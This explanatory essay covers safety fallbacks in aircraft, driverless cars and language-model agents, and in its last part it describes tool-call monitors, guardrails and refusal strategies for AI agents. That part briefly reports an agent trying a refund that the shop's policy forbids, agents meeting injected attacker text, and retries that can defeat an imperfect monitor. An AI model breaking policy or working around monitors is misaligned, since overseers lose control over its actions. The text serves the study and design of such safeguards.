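The main industry standard for such fallbacks is ASTM F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International. It grew out of the work on preventing ground collisions. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of slides by the engineers Hook and Skoog, describes how they adapted the fighter system to small drones and light aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration saw this work as a way to certify autonomy, and ASTM published the first version of the standard in October 2017. The 2021 version, F3269-21, describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of a complex function, such as a neural network.

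Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, set out NASA's preliminary recommendations and compare them with the standard.

| Part | ASTM F3269-21 | NASA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An input manager gives the monitor assured data | The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid and trusted |
| Monitor | Developers build it to the level of assurance that the safety analysis demands | It is as independent as possible of the function it checks, and detects violations early enough for the backup to act |
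| Switch | Exactly one source controls the output at any time | Switching back and forth does not make the aircraft unstable |
| Backup | Its output is ready at the moment of selection | It is safe from any state in which the monitor may call on it, and survives whatever disabled the main function |

The original MCAS would have failed the test in the first row of the table, because nothing confirmed the reading from its one sensor. The handover on Air France 447 would have failed the test in the last row, because the blocked probes affected both the autopilot and the crew.

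Brat and Pai also ask for a self-test in response to false readings in the monitor itself, and for records that engineers can analyse after each flight. They are more permissive about false alarms than the designers of Auto GCAS, and say that a higher rate may be tolerable when the monitor guards against something more serious. This is reasonable if the backup takes over from software, but riskier with a human pilot, who can switch the monitor off.

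The two documents differ most on how carefully engineers must still develop the AI. According to Brat and Pai, the ASTM standard supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not gone through the traditional development checks. NASA's recommendations keep all existing obligations in force because safety depends on the whole system and its parts may interact in unexpected ways. But the standard also tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed function, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

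Some arithmetic supports NASA's caution. Hobbs and colleagues cite the civil aviation rule that the worst failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than one in a billion flight hours. If an AI pilot needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup together may fail only once in a million rescues. Flight tests cannot come close to demonstrating that. By the same rule as for false-alarm rates, 1,670 recoveries without a failure show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 560 fail, assuming that the tests were independent and representative. To meet the standard on that evidence alone, the AI would have to need rescuing no more than once in about 1.8 million hours. Better evidence about the fallback would make the standard easier to meet, as would an AI that needs rescuing less often.

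Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one that covers everything, because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. In their design, separate monitors deal with terrain, other aircraft, forbidden airspace and forced landings. If two monitors call for different manoeuvres, the "Moral Compass" component gives priority to the one guarding against the worse consequence. For example, a drone might have to enter forbidden airspace to avoid a helicopter. Somebody has to rank the hazards before the flight, because a backup that is safe against one hazard can cause another.

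### Proving that the switching is safe

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the switching pattern itself. In their model, the monitor checks the aircraft only at intervals, so up to τ seconds may pass before it detects a problem.

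To prove that an aircraft with such a monitor stays safe, engineers have to establish three things:

- At the start the aircraft is safe, and either the monitor's condition or the handover condition holds.
- Whatever the AI does between two checks, the aircraft stays safe. If the monitor's condition then fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it flies.

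If the system is designed to return control to the AI, engineers must also prove that the monitor's condition holds whenever the backup's turn ends. They can use a further rule to prove that the backup can bring the aircraft back to a state where the condition holds, but this only establishes that some run of the system reaches that state, not that every run does.

One of their examples is a drone that meets another head-on, perhaps while delivering a package between tall buildings. The backup doesn't stop the drone. It moves sideways while continuing forward, and returns control once the other drone is far enough behind. To stay at least a distance D apart, with sideways acceleration A and a top speed V for both, the backup must take over before the gap shrinks to

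D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time the drone takes to move sideways by a distance D. For D = 50 metres, V = 15 metres per second, A = 4 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the gap is 215 metres. Of this, 15 metres is needed because the checks happen at intervals.

In another example, a drone follows a leader, and its backup slows it to a minimum speed. If the drones' speeds differ by at most 10 metres per second, the follower brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the monitor checks the gap once per second, the follower may close 10 metres before the next check and another 25 metres while it slows down. To keep a required spacing of 20 metres, the backup must therefore take over at 55 metres. The formula printed in the paper gives only 44 metres, and it allows smaller gaps when checks are less frequent. This is presumably a misprint, since a drone that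 passed the check at 44.5 metres could end up 9.5 metres behind the leader. A machine-checked proof covers only the formula in the prover, so engineers still have to copy it correctly into the aircraft.

Slagel and colleagues treat the AI as a black box but assume that something else, such as the power of the motors, limits its speed. In their third example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. An AI flies it in the inner part, and a trusted controller turns it back in the surrounding ring. The aircraft cannot stop at the boundary, so the ring has to be wide enough for a whole turn plus the distance the aircraft covers between checks.

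### AI pilots and automatic landing

In the Have Remy project, the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin trained AI flight software to evade missiles. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, the team selected the best versions in simulation and then flew them over California in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Test pilots took off, handed control to the AI with a tablet and stood by to take over. AIAA (2026), the American aerospace engineers' association, relays a report that the aircraft evaded a simulated missile.

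The fallback in these flights was again a human crew, but one much better placed to take over than the crew of Air France 447. The pilots knew when the AI was flying and what manoeuvres it had planned, and taking over was their main job. A crew that has been cruising for hours is less ready, and an aircraft without a crew needs an automatic fallback.

Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified for a light aircraft in 2020, is an automatic fallback that lands the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself. It chooses a suitable runway, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a halt and shuts down the engine. The aircraft ends up stopped, much like a train at a red signal, but only after a long manoeuvre that needs working engines and controls, enough fuel and a runway within reach.

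Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically because of the low pressure. According to the operator, the two pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They could have switched Autoland off, but they left it in control, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

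## Driverless cars: stopping, pulling over and blocking the road

A driverless car can stop almost anywhere, which an aircraft can't. But a road, unlike a railway, has no signals to hold back the traffic behind a stopped vehicle. Another driver may run into the car, or an ambulance may be unable to get past.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the stop at the end of a car's fallback a minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre. The first term comes from J3016, in which the engineers' association SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The joint ISO and SAE version of J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an ISO standard for these manoeuvres, uses the same definition.

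A car may need to stop in this way because a component has failed or because it is about to leave the conditions its engineers designed it for, such as certain roads or weather. At Level 3 of automation, it may also stop because a person has not responded to a request to take over. At Level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

According to ISO, the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, and the car may break traffic rules to do so. The design is latched, meaning that the system cannot return to normal driving automatically once the manoeuvre has started. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to stop in the safest possible place and to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, except after severe failures. A vehicle may then leave only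 when its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that a "minimal risk condition" carries the least risk available in the situation, which may still be too much. The UN rules on automated driving use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates these rules to 24 June 2026.

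### Where should the car stop?

The British standards body BSI lists five types of minimal risk manoeuvre. The simplest uses only the brakes, and others add steering to stop in the same lane or an adjacent one. ISO's classification also includes stops on the shoulder. Proposed UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, adds leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

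| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The road bends |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane | The car blocks traffic, or someone hits it from behind |
| Pull over | Also sensors to the side and rear, and knowledge of where the shoulder is clear | A collision on the way across |
| Continue to an exit or parking space | Nearly everything, perhaps at lower speed | The fault gets worse on the way |

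A car needs the most working equipment to reach the places with the least traffic. Stopping in a straight line requires the least equipment, but on the bend described earlier, a car braking from 15 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared stops about 4 metres outside its intended path, probably in another lane or off the road.

To pull over, the car has to detect traffic coming from behind. Suppose it has slowed to 15 metres per second, the traffic in the next lane is travelling at 30, and crossing that lane takes four seconds. A car behind gains 60 metres in that time, so the rear sensors need a range of well over 60 metres unless the other driver brakes.

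A car with damaged sensors may still be able to continue slowly. With the brakes from the earlier example (5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds), a car that can detect obstacles only 10 metres ahead can stop in time at speeds up to about 9 metres per second, or 33 km/h. That speed is acceptable in a side street but dangerous on a motorway. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (laser distance sensor), which might halt immediately.

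An essay from Stanford CIS (2022), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, considers whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as a minimal risk condition. It distinguishes the condition that the automated system can attain from the one that people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect system could only stop in the lane, so the two conditions are the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do, but the rest of the car could have reached the shoulder. By the essay's standard, the system has failed in the second case, even if it chose correctly among its remaining options.

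Without such a standard, a system that always stops in its lane would meet the definition just because it can't do anything else. It would qualify as Level 4, although such systems have long been the usual example of Level 3. The distinction also matters for monitors, because it prevents designers from counting every completed fallback as a success.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman near Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. News reports of its findings give this sequence:

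1. The Cruise car correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, which was one car length ahead in the next lane.
2. It slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident.
3. It stopped, with the woman trapped underneath.
4. Its software classified the collision as a side impact.
5. It therefore tried to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres).

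The woman survived with severe injuries. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the wrong classification led the car to move towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to three errors by the system, which failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and misjudged its own position.

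Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane. The fallback worked as its designers intended, but this was a different kind of accident. The fallback also relied on the normal driving software's incorrect model of the surroundings, so checking the classification would have helped only if the check used other evidence, such as a sensor under the car.

The Cruise car had already stopped when it made its worst decision, which was to move again. Staying there would have blocked a lane until somebody came to look, whereas moving could kill anyone underneath. Because moving risks much greater harm, a car that has hit a person should stay put unless it has good evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear. Cruise's recall in November 2023 went in this direction by changing the software on 950 cars to keep them stationary after collisions of this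 kind.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same crash as an example of a sudden stop that caused more harm. In Exponent's sequence of events, however, the additional injuries came from the car moving again rather than from the stop.

The EU rules do not clearly prevent another case of a driverless car dragging somebody as it pulls over after an accident. The automated system must aim to stop the vehicle and then aim to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It needs a check before it resumes normal operation, but not before it pulls over, because pulling over is part of the manoeuvre. The requirement to choose the safest possible place would rule out dragging somebody there, but only if the system has detected the person.

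Cruise's dealings with the authorities made matters worse. Fortune (2024) reports that the company at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the day after the crash.

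### San Francisco without traffic lights

The second case began on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start at about 1:09 p.m. and the number of customers affected at about 130,000. The fire disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). This case involved no injury like the one in the first, and most of the cars probably had no fault.

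Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars went through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a San Francisco power outage, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

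Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves. The city had already asked residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo says it wanted to avoid adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This is a reasonable defence of the original rule, because a junction without lights, perhaps with a police officer directing traffic by hand, is difficult to handle. A wrong decision there could kill someone, while a short wait does little harm. The rule became a problem because Waymo kept it as the fleet grew, and a power cut then affected hundreds of junctions at once.

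The company has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. The first change addresses the cause most directly, but it makes the cars depend on more shared information. If the cars wrongly received word of a power cut, the whole fleet could become less cautious at once.

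### Why a fleet stops together

A company that measures stops car by car can miss failures that stop many cars at once. For example, in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each spend 0.1% of their time stopped in a traffic lane, an average of one car is blocking a lane at any moment. If the stops are independent, the chance that ten or more cars are blocking lanes at a given moment is about 1 in 9 million. If a shared cause also stops 100 cars together in traffic lanes for one hour in every thousand, the average rises only from 1 to 1.1, but about every six weeks the city has an hour with 100 blocked lanes.

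Cars in a fleet run the same software, use the same maps and mobile networks, and drive through the same weather, so one problem can stop several of them at once. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather, as designed, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The harm formula for monitors does not account for cars stopping together.

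A second computer in each car does not help here, because it will detect the same dark traffic light and apply the same rule.

### Remote assistance as a shared resource

Cars in a fleet share their remote assistants, so remote assistance is not an independent fallback for each car. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, ten assistants who each take half a minute per request can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request every 100 minutes, so the fleet sends 10 a minute and hardly any car has to wait.

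In a power cut, each moving car meets a dark traffic signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten, so the fleet of 1,000 cars now sends 50 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 240 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 12 minutes to reach an assistant. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the backlog stops growing when 600 cars are standing still and each wait lasts half an hour.

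| Share of dark signals at which a car requests confirmation | Requests per minute if all cars are moving | Cars waiting in the end | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | few | short |
| 5% | 25 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 50 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 100 | 800 | 40 minutes |

A rule that works well at 2% therefore fails badly at 10%. The company could avoid the backlog at 10% with more than 25 assistants, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. The calculation also underestimates the problem, because it assumes that a waiting car never blocks another. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others in the San Francisco power cut, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult when remote assistance treats every car separately. It would be better to answer the car at the front of a queue first, and perhaps to apply one answer to every car at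 the same junction until conditions there change.

Getting a car moving again after a minimal risk manoeuvre takes longer than confirming a turn at a junction. Kröger and Brettin, who concentrate on privately used cars, write that the remote operator must understand the scene inside and outside the car, find out whether the cause of the stop has gone, and decide whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or move it elsewhere with reduced performance. They expect operators to make errors because the work is monotonous until it suddenly becomes demanding. If ten operators needed three minutes for each of 300 stopped cars, the last car would wait an hour and a half.

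The connection can also fail. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. One is a lost radio link, which also cuts the car off from the operator who is supposed to release it. A power cut or an earthquake could disable traffic signals and mobile masts at the same time.

Under the EU rules, a remote operator may not drive the car, even with a good connection, but can ask it to move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, a car needs a minute to clear 100 metres of road. The rules also let a car leave its stop without an operator if it passes a self-check. Kröger and Brettin point out that the ISO standard always requires human interaction, which is safer for a single car with an undetected fault but slower when hundreds have stopped for a cause that has clearly passed.

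### Emergency access

Blocked lanes matter most when ambulances and fire engines are busiest, and storms, power cuts and earthquakes can both stop many driverless cars at once and cause emergencies. After the San Francisco power cut, Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that regulators should now require some proof that driverless cars would cope with an earthquake.

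Tandon and colleagues describe a single driverless car that stopped in the road in Austin in 2026, after a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it away by hand. San Francisco's transport agency had complained in 2023 about repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses, trams and other traffic.

Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to recognise people with authority over traffic and follow their gestures and spoken instructions, with remote guidance where necessary. That would have helped in Austin. But their table of 11 incidents and complaints doesn't count trips or harmless stops, so readers can't tell from it how often stopping goes wrong. Making cars less likely to stop also wouldn't fix four of the 11, where part of the problem was that a car moved when it should have stayed where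 it was, for example by driving through an emergency scene into fallen wires.

### What regulators require

The new UN rules consist of a regulation, which is binding on members such as the EU and Japan once they apply it, and a parallel text that countries such as the United States and China can use as a template. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule of its own for these systems.

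The drafts also addressed unreasonable disruption of traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), but the expert group left remote assistance for later work. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance clarifying that systems must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their design conditions, whether or not they have a human fallback.

Reporting requirements are weaker. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April paper on the draft, points out that the text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur while it is stopped there. A car that blocks an ambulance could therefore count as a successful fallback. A car waiting for a remote worker's answer may not count as a fallback, since ISO treats temporary stops within the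 design conditions as part of normal driving. Regulators who want to know how often driverless cars block roads would have to ask for the place and duration of every unplanned stop, however the stop is classified.

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, lets officials close an area in an emergency by sending a manufacturer an electronic notice. From July 2026, the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This suits a shooting or a fire on one street. In a citywide power cut, the order would also reach cars stuck waiting for remote confirmation, which could leave only if the manufacturer lets them move without it.

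## Language-model agents: skipping, replacing or redirecting a tool call

Ending a language-model agent's run in the middle of a task is often a safe fallback, because a stopped agent doesn't create a traffic hazard as a stopped car can. But the task remains unfinished. A customer may not get a refund, for example, and a task with a deadline can fail while the agent does nothing. Replacing a tool call also creates a problem that replacing a motor command doesn't. The agent chooses its next step from a written record of what its tools have returned, and a monitor that replaces a call changes that record.

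### Where the monitor sits

A tool is a function that the model can call by writing its name and arguments, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool-calling loop formally. With a monitor in place, the loop runs as follows.

1. The model writes a call.
2. The harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, extracts the call from the text.
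3. The monitor checks the call against its rules, the earlier calls and sometimes the contents of a database.
4. The tool carries out the call and returns a result.
5. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next step.

If the monitor blocks the call at the third step, there is no result at the fourth, so the harness has to supply something else or end the run. The monitor therefore has four options: end the run, skip the call silently, return a refusal that explains the problem, or have a compliant substitute carried out.

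### A flagged refund

Kamath and colleagues take one test case from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. A customer wants to return everything in an order paid for by credit card and have the refund sent to a PayPal account. The shop's rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had these rules in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. Suppose a monitor flags that tool call.

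| Outcome | The money | The agent's record | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Stays with the shop | Ends here | A member of staff takes over, or nobody does |
| Skip silently | Stays with the shop | A refund call and no error | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way |
| Explained refusal | Stays with the shop for now | The rule and the permitted payment methods | The agent offers the credit card or a gift card |
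| Compliant substitute | Goes to the credit card | A refund to the credit card, if the monitor reports the change | The agent explains the change to the customer |

The first three outcomes have the same immediate effect on the money, but the silent no-op does the most damage later. Many tools return little or nothing when they succeed, so the model will probably treat an empty result as a completed refund. It then closes the case and notes in the customer's file that the shop has paid. When the customer complains two weeks later, another agent may read the note and refuse the refund. A robot's sensors would show that its arm had not moved, but the agent relies on the result of the call, which the monitor has falsified. The agent could check the order, but nothing in its record gives it a reason to.

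Silently skipping a tool call is reasonable only when no later step depends on the call, for instance when the agent tries to send the same email twice. Otherwise, the system should at least record accurately that the call was skipped.

Another weakness, specific to the compliant substitute, is that the customer didn't ask for it. The rules of τ-bench require an agent to get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction, and *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing confirmation as a safety violation. A monitor that redirected the refund to the credit card without asking would therefore break the confirmation rule to enforce another rule. In this case an explained refusal is better, because it lets the agent ask the customer.

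### ReGuard: learning how to recover

Leaving the refund unpaid for a few minutes harms nobody. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose refusal to act can itself cause harm. The paper first appeared online in October 2025 and then in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter of the kind that Hsu and colleagues describe, but it works from text. It is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters, and it reads the same sort of description as the agent. This one network serves as both monitor and recovery policy. For each action, it estimates the safety value, which is the margin to failure that would remain afterwards. ReGuard lets the agent's action through if its value is positive. Otherwise, it sends the action with the highest value.

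ReGuard learned these values by trial and error in simulators, from outcomes such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. Most guardrails for language models instead learn from text labeled by people or other models.

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed along a short road with two round obstacles. At each step, a text describes the car's position, its heading and the distances around it, and the driver answers a multiple-choice question by choosing to steer left, right or straight on. The recovery policy first drove the whole way by itself.

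| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of a filter that knew the car's exact state. The third row suggests that the training signal mattered a great deal, since the same small model did far worse when it learned from another model's opinion of each action. (GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for this task, and GPT-5 had little time to reason, so their results are not the best that large models could do.)

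ReGuard was worse at monitoring than at driving. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which the recovery policy failed. In the other cases it overestimated what the recovery policy could do, which is the error that breaks a safety filter's guarantee.

### Why the guardrail that stopped had the fewest crashes

Pandya and colleagues then let ordinary language models drive and used ReGuard only to intervene. For comparison, they trained a guardrail modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Its only response was to stop the car. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but the cars it protected reached the goal no more often than cars without one.

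Both results follow from how Pandya and colleagues counted a stop. The simulated car has no brakes, so "stop" meant ending the simulation, and a run ended this way counted as neither a crash nor a success. Suppose an unguarded model reaches the goal in 30 of 100 runs and crashes in 70. A perfect guardrail of this kind would end those 70 runs just before the crash. It would score 30 successes and no failures, although on a real road the 70 cars would still be heading for an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues themselves describe this as cheating.

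Giving the stop-only guardrail a recovery policy didn't help much either, even when that policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The monitor looked only one action ahead, so it often detected danger too late for the car to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driving model because its monitor had learned to intervene while ReGuard's recovery policy could still work.

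### Shopping carts, advice and the limits of ReGuard

The shopping test is closer to what agents do today. An agent starts with a cart that costs more than the user's $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. A guardrail that only blocked bad removals would leave the cart over budget at the deadline. ReGuard brought 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 of 8 for the small model before training. GPT-4o also managed 7 of 8, without special training. With only eight carts, one changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the test shows little more than that the method works outside driving.

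In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, itself a language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. But ReGuard intervened in 62% and 72% of the steps, respectively. The researchers also supplied it with the correct steering choice, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

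ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably detects whether something harmful has happened, and few such simulators exist for agents' work. A shop could simulate its order database fairly easily, but not what a customer does after getting the wrong refund. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of safety, so a new budget rule might require more training. Training for the shopping test took 150 hours on one graphics card. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee.

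### Substitutes that satisfy written rules

Customer service, unlike driving, has a rulebook. If engineers can express the rules precisely, the monitor doesn't have to learn what is safe. Kamath and colleagues built a system like this called Agent-C. One of its rules is that the agent must identify a user before opening an order, and that user must own the order.

When the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of earlier calls and uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether the rules can still hold. If they can, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. When the model's internals are accessible, Agent-C checks the call as the model writes it and goes back only as far as necessary, but with commercial models it has to prompt again from the start.

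The model therefore supplies the substitute, and the monitor only rejects calls until one is acceptable. Wan and colleagues showed that such retries can defeat an imperfect monitor. Here the monitor checks the written rules exactly, so retries don't increase the risk of breaking them, though they might produce a call that is harmful in a way the rules don't cover.

If no attempt succeeds, Agent-C issues a no-op named `emit_error`. This call changes nothing in the shop's database and leaves no false record, because it writes the possible reasons for the failure into the text that the model reads next. In the refund case, the agent with Agent-C declined to pay the PayPal account and transferred the customer to a member of staff.

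Kamath and colleagues tested the system on the 115 shop and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench.

| Model | Followed the rules: without / with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules: without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% / 100% | 71.8% / 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% / 100% | 66.1% / 70.6% |

Completion rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. On the shop tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% without a guardrail and 53.3% with Agent-C. With monitors that only reject bad calls, it completed 37.4% when the monitor was rule-based and 9.6% when the monitor was a language model acting as judge. Some of Agent-C's advantage over these two monitors comes from better detection, because they also missed violations.

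The 100% applies to the rules as engineers wrote them, so if someone translates the shop's policy wrongly, Agent-C will enforce the wrong rule. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models could translate policies into their rule language. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into a different formal language had the right meaning.

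Like most monitors, Agent-C is also better at enforcing prohibitions than obligations. A rule can require an agent to close every file it opens. If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error but does not insert the missing call, which an edit automaton could do. Its proof covers only runs that end without such an error.

### How refusing a call can complete a task

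A simpler monitor only refuses calls, which can also raise the success rate. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline benchmark in which the tools carry out any correctly written call, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

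Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that check a proposed change against the database and the policy. One gate blocks cancellations of ineligible bookings. When a gate rejects a call, the call never reaches the tool, and the agent receives the reason instead. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repetition with 750 runs found nearly the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger model gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues have not repeated that test.

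As expected, most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. With gpt-4o-mini, these 26 tasks accounted for 25 of the 31 additional successes. In one of the clearest cases, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The correct result is an unchanged booking, so refusing the call is most of what the task requires.

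The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 rejections. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. Their figures only partly support this, since removing that gate from a set of five lowered the success rate by just 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. A gate with a high false-alarm rate can make more tasks fail than it saves, and this can be detected only by auditing its rejections.

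Gates did not improve the success rate in a test with shop tools that already refuse forbidden calls. The rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance, though a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls probably contributed. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative.

If a gate crashes, the system lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid needless refusals, but it is the opposite of the railway's rule that a fault should withdraw permission. Letting the call through may be acceptable for a baggage allowance, but for payments the system should probably block the call and report that it could not be checked.

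### What the refusal should contain

Reddy and colleagues could not separate the effect of the block from that of the explanation. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Environment Steering* by changing only what happens after a violation. Their monitor stores the agent's tool calls and results in database tables and tracks which records each argument came from. If a customer asks to buy the same shirt again, the product number in the purchase must come from the order history, not from, say, an advertisement in an email.

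All three responses tested with the open model Qwen3 235B reduced successful attacks to about zero on tasks in which the agent encounters text from an attacker.

| Response to a violation | Change in task success, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Refuse with a general message | −10.5 points |
| Refuse with the rule, the relevant records and permitted sources | +6.5 points |

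The choice between these responses did not affect security, but the first and the last differed by more than 40 points in completed tasks. Most runs triggered the monitor at least once, so ending a run at the first violation left most of the work unfinished. The general message told the agent that it had violated a security policy, but not which one or what to do about it.

The test may have unfairly favored the detailed refusals. A language model wrote the rules separately for each task, with examples that the researchers had corrected, and some of the messages nearly give the answer, such as one that tells the agent to buy the shirt from the order history. A company that writes general rules for thousands of requests couldn't be so specific and would probably see a smaller gain. Rules written this way can also be too strict. On another benchmark, they blocked some safe actions by Kimi K2.5,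 which had been almost perfect without them, and its success rate fell.

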